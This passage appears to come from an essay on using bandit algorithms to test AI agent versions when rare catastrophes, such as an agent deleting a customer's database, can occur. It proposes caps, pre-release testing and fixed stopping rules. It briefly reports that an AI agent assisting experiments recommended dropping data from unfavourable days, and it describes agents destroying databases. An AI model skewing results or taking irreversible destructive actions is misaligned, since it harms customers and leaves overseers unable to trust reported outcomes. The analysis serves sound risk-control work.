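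Finally, the harm has to count against the version that caused it. The tutoring program Khanmigo usually assigns versions by conversation, so a student may get one version today and another tomorrow. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) explains that this gives more independent data points. It is a sensible choice when conversations don't affect each other, but an agent's work in one task often affects later ones. B might leave behind a faulty script that deletes the data during a later task assigned to A. If this happens with half of B's catastrophes and the two versions share traffic equally, B's recorded average is $0.85 and A's is $0.75, so the algorithm would drop A, the safe version. Assigning all of a customer's tasks to one version largely solves this, but it gives fewer independent data points.

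### A ceiling on the loss

Most of the guarantees also require a limit on how bad a single outcome can be. MaRaB, CVaR-UCB and Bernstein-UCB use the range of rewards, GenCB sets aside a budget large enough to cover the worst case, and the bound on realised harm uses a noise width. Conformal policy control, which reweights a safe policy's records, requires a value for the largest possible harm.

When the loss is a bill, Qin and colleagues can compute the maximum cost of a call because providers charge by the token and cap the length of a response, at 128,000 tokens for one of the models the paper mentions. A company can set a similar maximum for other losses. If an agent's credentials let it into only one folder, and the company keeps a backup that the agent can't access, the worst case is the time it takes to restore that folder.

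Without such engineering, the ceiling may exist only in the company's records. OrcaRouter treats every cost above a fixed level as equal to that level, which is useful for routing because it keeps one expensive request from distorting the estimates. But suppose a grader gives a quality score of 0 to a task that destroys a customer's data. The catastrophe then lowers B's quality score by at most one point on that task, or 0.00001 points per task on average, so any visible improvement on ordinary tasks would outweigh it.

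A company that doesn't know the ceiling on losses can't just enter a very large number, because that would make the pessimistic methods refuse B and the optimistic ones explore B for longer. The number also has to describe the right person's loss. A contract that limits the company's liability to $50,000 doesn't establish what the data were worth to the customer.

### A fallback that is safe by a known margin

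Conservative bandits return to a baseline, SafeOpt and the safe linear bandits start from an action known to be safe, and the abstaining agent does nothing. A router can easily be given such a safe option. When no model fits the remaining budget, Hosseini and colleagues' router gives no answer, which uses none of the budget and earns no reward.

An established product can be nearly as good a fallback. If A has completed 100 million tasks without destroying any data, its catastrophe rate is below about 3 in 100 million with 95% confidence, well under a limit of 1 in 10 million. A young company whose product has completed a million tasks without destroying any data can show only that the rate is below about 3 in a million, so it can't establish from its own record that the fallback meets the limit.

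Doing nothing is safe only if the agent hasn't started the task. Suppose the algorithm withdraws B after B has moved half of a customer's records to a new database. Stopping there leaves the customer with two incomplete databases, and A has never had to continue from that point. A safe fallback therefore has to include a way to finish or reverse work in progress.

Refusing can also leave a product that answers very few questions. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests a method that keeps a language model's error rate below a chosen limit by declining to answer. On one set of medical questions, it declined every question when the limit was 5% or 10%. At 15%, it answered 29% of them and got 11% of those wrong. It did much better on school mathematics, answering 72% of questions under a 5% limit with an error rate of 2.6%. The method stayed within its limits in all 480 test runs, but even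 the strictest limit, 5%, is 5,000 times B's catastrophe rate.

### A product that stays the same

UCB, Thompson sampling and most of their cautious variants assume that each arm's reward distribution never changes, so their confidence bounds give a result from last year as much weight as one from this morning.

A company can help keep each arm stable by fixing the model version, prompt and tools for the length of an experiment, and treating any change as a new arm. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that GitHub's A/B tests of its coding assistant ran for only 5 to 14 days, and a product may well stay stable for that long. However, ruling out a catastrophe rate of 1 in 500,000 takes 1.5 million harmless tasks, or 15 days at 100,000 tasks a day. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million takes 300 days at that pace. Taberner-Miller points out that providers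 sometimes update models without notice, and a company can't hold its customers' systems constant.

The usual remedy is to forget old data. In ParetoBandit, a result loses about 95% of its weight after 1,000 requests. This lets the router quickly detect a fall in a model's quality, but prevents it from accumulating evidence about rare events. Its memory is equivalent to about 333 results, and 333 harmless tasks show only that the catastrophe rate is below about 0.9%. That limit is about 4,500 times the catastrophe rate at which B would match A.

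The router would forget a catastrophe just as quickly. Suppose the company applied this rate of forgetting to rewards in dollars and stopped using B after it destroyed a database. After about 4,400 more requests, roughly an hour's traffic, that result would carry so little weight that one harmless task would lift B's average above A's again. The router is also designed to retry models it hasn't used recently. A company that wants old routine results to fade but catastrophes to keep counting has to keep a separate, permanent record of severe harm.

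### One flaw that strikes every task

The calculations for B have mostly assumed that each task has a small, independent chance of disaster. The theorems often need a somewhat weaker assumption. Dragazis and Pacchiano, for example, allow one round to depend on earlier ones as long as the noise averages zero given everything that has happened so far. Separate customers also have separate databases, so a disaster for one customer needn't affect another.

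*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) shows how useful independence can be. Its method releases a new version in stages. Before each stage, it estimates the effect on users so far and calculates how many users can get the new version with only a low chance of exhausting a fixed harm budget. It never gives the new version to more than half of users. A total 5% chance of exhausting the budget over ten stages allows about 0.5% per stage.

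In simulations with 500 users per stage, the method exhausted the budget in about 1.2% of runs, even when the outcomes had heavier tails than the normal distribution used in its calculations. It failed when the new version got steadily worse from one stage to the next, because those calculations always treat the next stage as similar to the earlier ones. The method would also fail to limit exposure to B. With no catastrophe in the data, it would soon give B half of the users.

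Suppose B handles 100,000 tasks a day and the algorithm updates once a day. Just after one of these updates, a storage service changes a default setting. The command that B uses on every task to archive old files now deletes the live ones instead, so every task destroys a database. Under the old assumptions, B would destroy one database a day on average, and the chance of destroying ten or more in a day would be about 1 in 9 million.

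The algorithm has already decided the day's traffic. It makes no difference whether it maximises the average or CVaR, or whether it uses an upper or a lower confidence bound, because none of these calculations takes place until the next update. The number of tasks exposed is at most

tasks per day on B × (days until the company records the harm + days between updates).

| Time until the harm is on record | Time between updates | Tasks exposed | Loss at $50,000 each |
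|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes | 347 | $17 million |
| None | 2 hours | 8,333 | $417 million |
| None | 1 day | 100,000 | $5 billion |
| 1 day | 1 day | 200,000 | $10 billion |

The shorter intervals are realistic. TensorZero typically recalculates its traffic shares every few minutes. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its autocomplete model and collect data from it.

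A more cautious algorithm might have been giving B fewer tasks when the change came, but this would have helped only by acting as a cap. Most of these algorithms become less cautious after enough harmless results, and B had no recorded harm until that night. Under any of them, a fixed cap of 1,000 tasks between updates would have limited the damage to 1,000 databases, provided the harm was recorded by the next update.

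An alarm that stops B at the first deletion would do much better than waiting for an update, but it would also have to interrupt the tasks already in progress, which number about 700 at any moment if each takes ten minutes. Moving the traffic to the fallback, A, would continue the damage if A uses the same archive command.

### Whether customers accept the risk

Some of these algorithms limit harm to later users by learning from harm to earlier ones, so the company's claim to protect users depends on their consent, which no theorem about bandits requires.

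There is a good case for experimenting without asking each person first. Every new version is partly untested, and trying it on a few people exposes fewer of them to possible faults than releasing it to everyone. For a change in wording or layout, the possible harm is too small to justify interrupting anyone to ask. Copilot's experiments began by selecting a small share of eligible users at random, so most people were never exposed to an unproven version.

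General consent to product testing is a much weaker justification when a customer could lose an archive. A customer who gives B 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of losing data. If the customer bears the $50,000 loss, fair compensation for the risk is $500, but B earns the company only an extra $100 on those tasks, so the company can't afford to pay for informed consent. For safer B, which destroys data once in a million tasks, fair compensation is $50, which the company could pay. Whether the company could afford fair compensation seems a useful test of an experiment, at least where money can make up for the loss.

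Asking for volunteers also changes the evidence. Volunteers may try the new version on projects they don't much care about, with simpler systems and fewer stray credentials. Suppose all of B's catastrophes happen on credential problems, which volunteers have a tenth as often as other customers. Among volunteers, B then destroys data once in a million tasks and averages $1.05, so it is the better arm for them. The company would then release B to everyone else based on that result.

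Consent also has to come from the people who could be harmed. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the people waiting to collect their rental cars had never used the agent and couldn't have agreed to the risk.

### A design these results suggest

The following design is an inference from the results above, and nobody appears to have tested the whole combination.

1. Test every version for severe harm before it reaches a customer, on disposable copies and with tasks chosen to provoke failures. Clear only those versions whose estimated risk is below a fixed limit.
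2. Let an ordinary bandit choose among the cleared versions on quality and cost. A severe harm removes a version from the list instead of lowering its score.
3. Cap the number of tasks that a new version may start between updates, however good its results look.
4. Require approval for any irreversible action, or make the action reversible, for instance by holding deleted files for 30 days.
5. Write down before the experiment which events will stop it and who may restart it.

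The first step provides most of the protection, but it can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. The cap limits the damage when that happens, and the fourth step reduces how much each task can destroy. With these measures, the bandit doesn't have to learn about catastrophes, so its usual assumptions about noise become reasonable again.

The stopping rule needs protection from the people running the experiment and from their software. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that an AI agent helping with experiments sometimes recommended removing readings from unfavourable days, which could include the day on which B destroys a database. The paper recommends basing launch decisions on metrics, success criteria and a duration fixed beforehand. TensorZero's statistical test can check for a winner at any time without inflating the error rate,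 so comparisons of ordinary quality don't need a fixed duration. For severe harm, the rule can be much simpler. One confirmed case stops the version, and only a named person can restart it.

How much the cap slows the rollout depends on how much damage one task can do. Suppose the company could repair or fully compensate for $1 million of damage from a single flaw. The cap on tasks between updates is then $1 million divided by the largest possible loss from one task. The table shows the earnings the company would give up if the new version were harmless, earned an extra ten cents a task and could otherwise handle 100,000 tasks a day. It assumes that the company records any harm before the next update.

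| Largest loss from one task | Time between updates | Cap per update | Tasks per day | Earnings forgone per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 day | 20 | 20 | $9,998 |
| $50,000 | 10 minutes | 20 | 2,880 | $9,712 |
| $500 | 1 day | 2,000 | 2,000 | $9,800 |
| $500 | 10 minutes | 2,000 | 100,000 | $0 |

Faster updates or smaller losses alone help very little. Together they stop the cap from slowing experiments, because a cap of 2,000 tasks is more than the 694 that arrive in ten minutes. Good backups and quick detection of harm would therefore speed up experiments more than a better bandit algorithm would. Under the strictest cap, an experiment that needs 1,000 tasks on the new version would take 50 days.

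Testing and approval cost less. If all the danger lies in credential problems, which make up one task in 1,000, about 30,000 tests on such problems without a catastrophe would show that the overall catastrophe rate is below 1 in 10 million. At $1 a test, this would cost three days of the extra earnings. Human approval for 1% of tasks would, as before, take a fifth of the extra earnings, and holding deleted files for a month would often cost less than approval.

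A limit of 1 in 10 million would also rule out some real improvements, such as Safer B, which earns five cents more per task than A after subtracting the cost of its catastrophes. At 100,000 tasks a day, rejecting Safer B costs the company about $1.8 million a year and prevents about 37 customers a year from losing their data. The limit is probably too strict if those losses are independent and customers are fully compensated. If the archives are irreplaceable, $1.8 million looks like a fair price, and the company should make that choice openly when it sets the limit.
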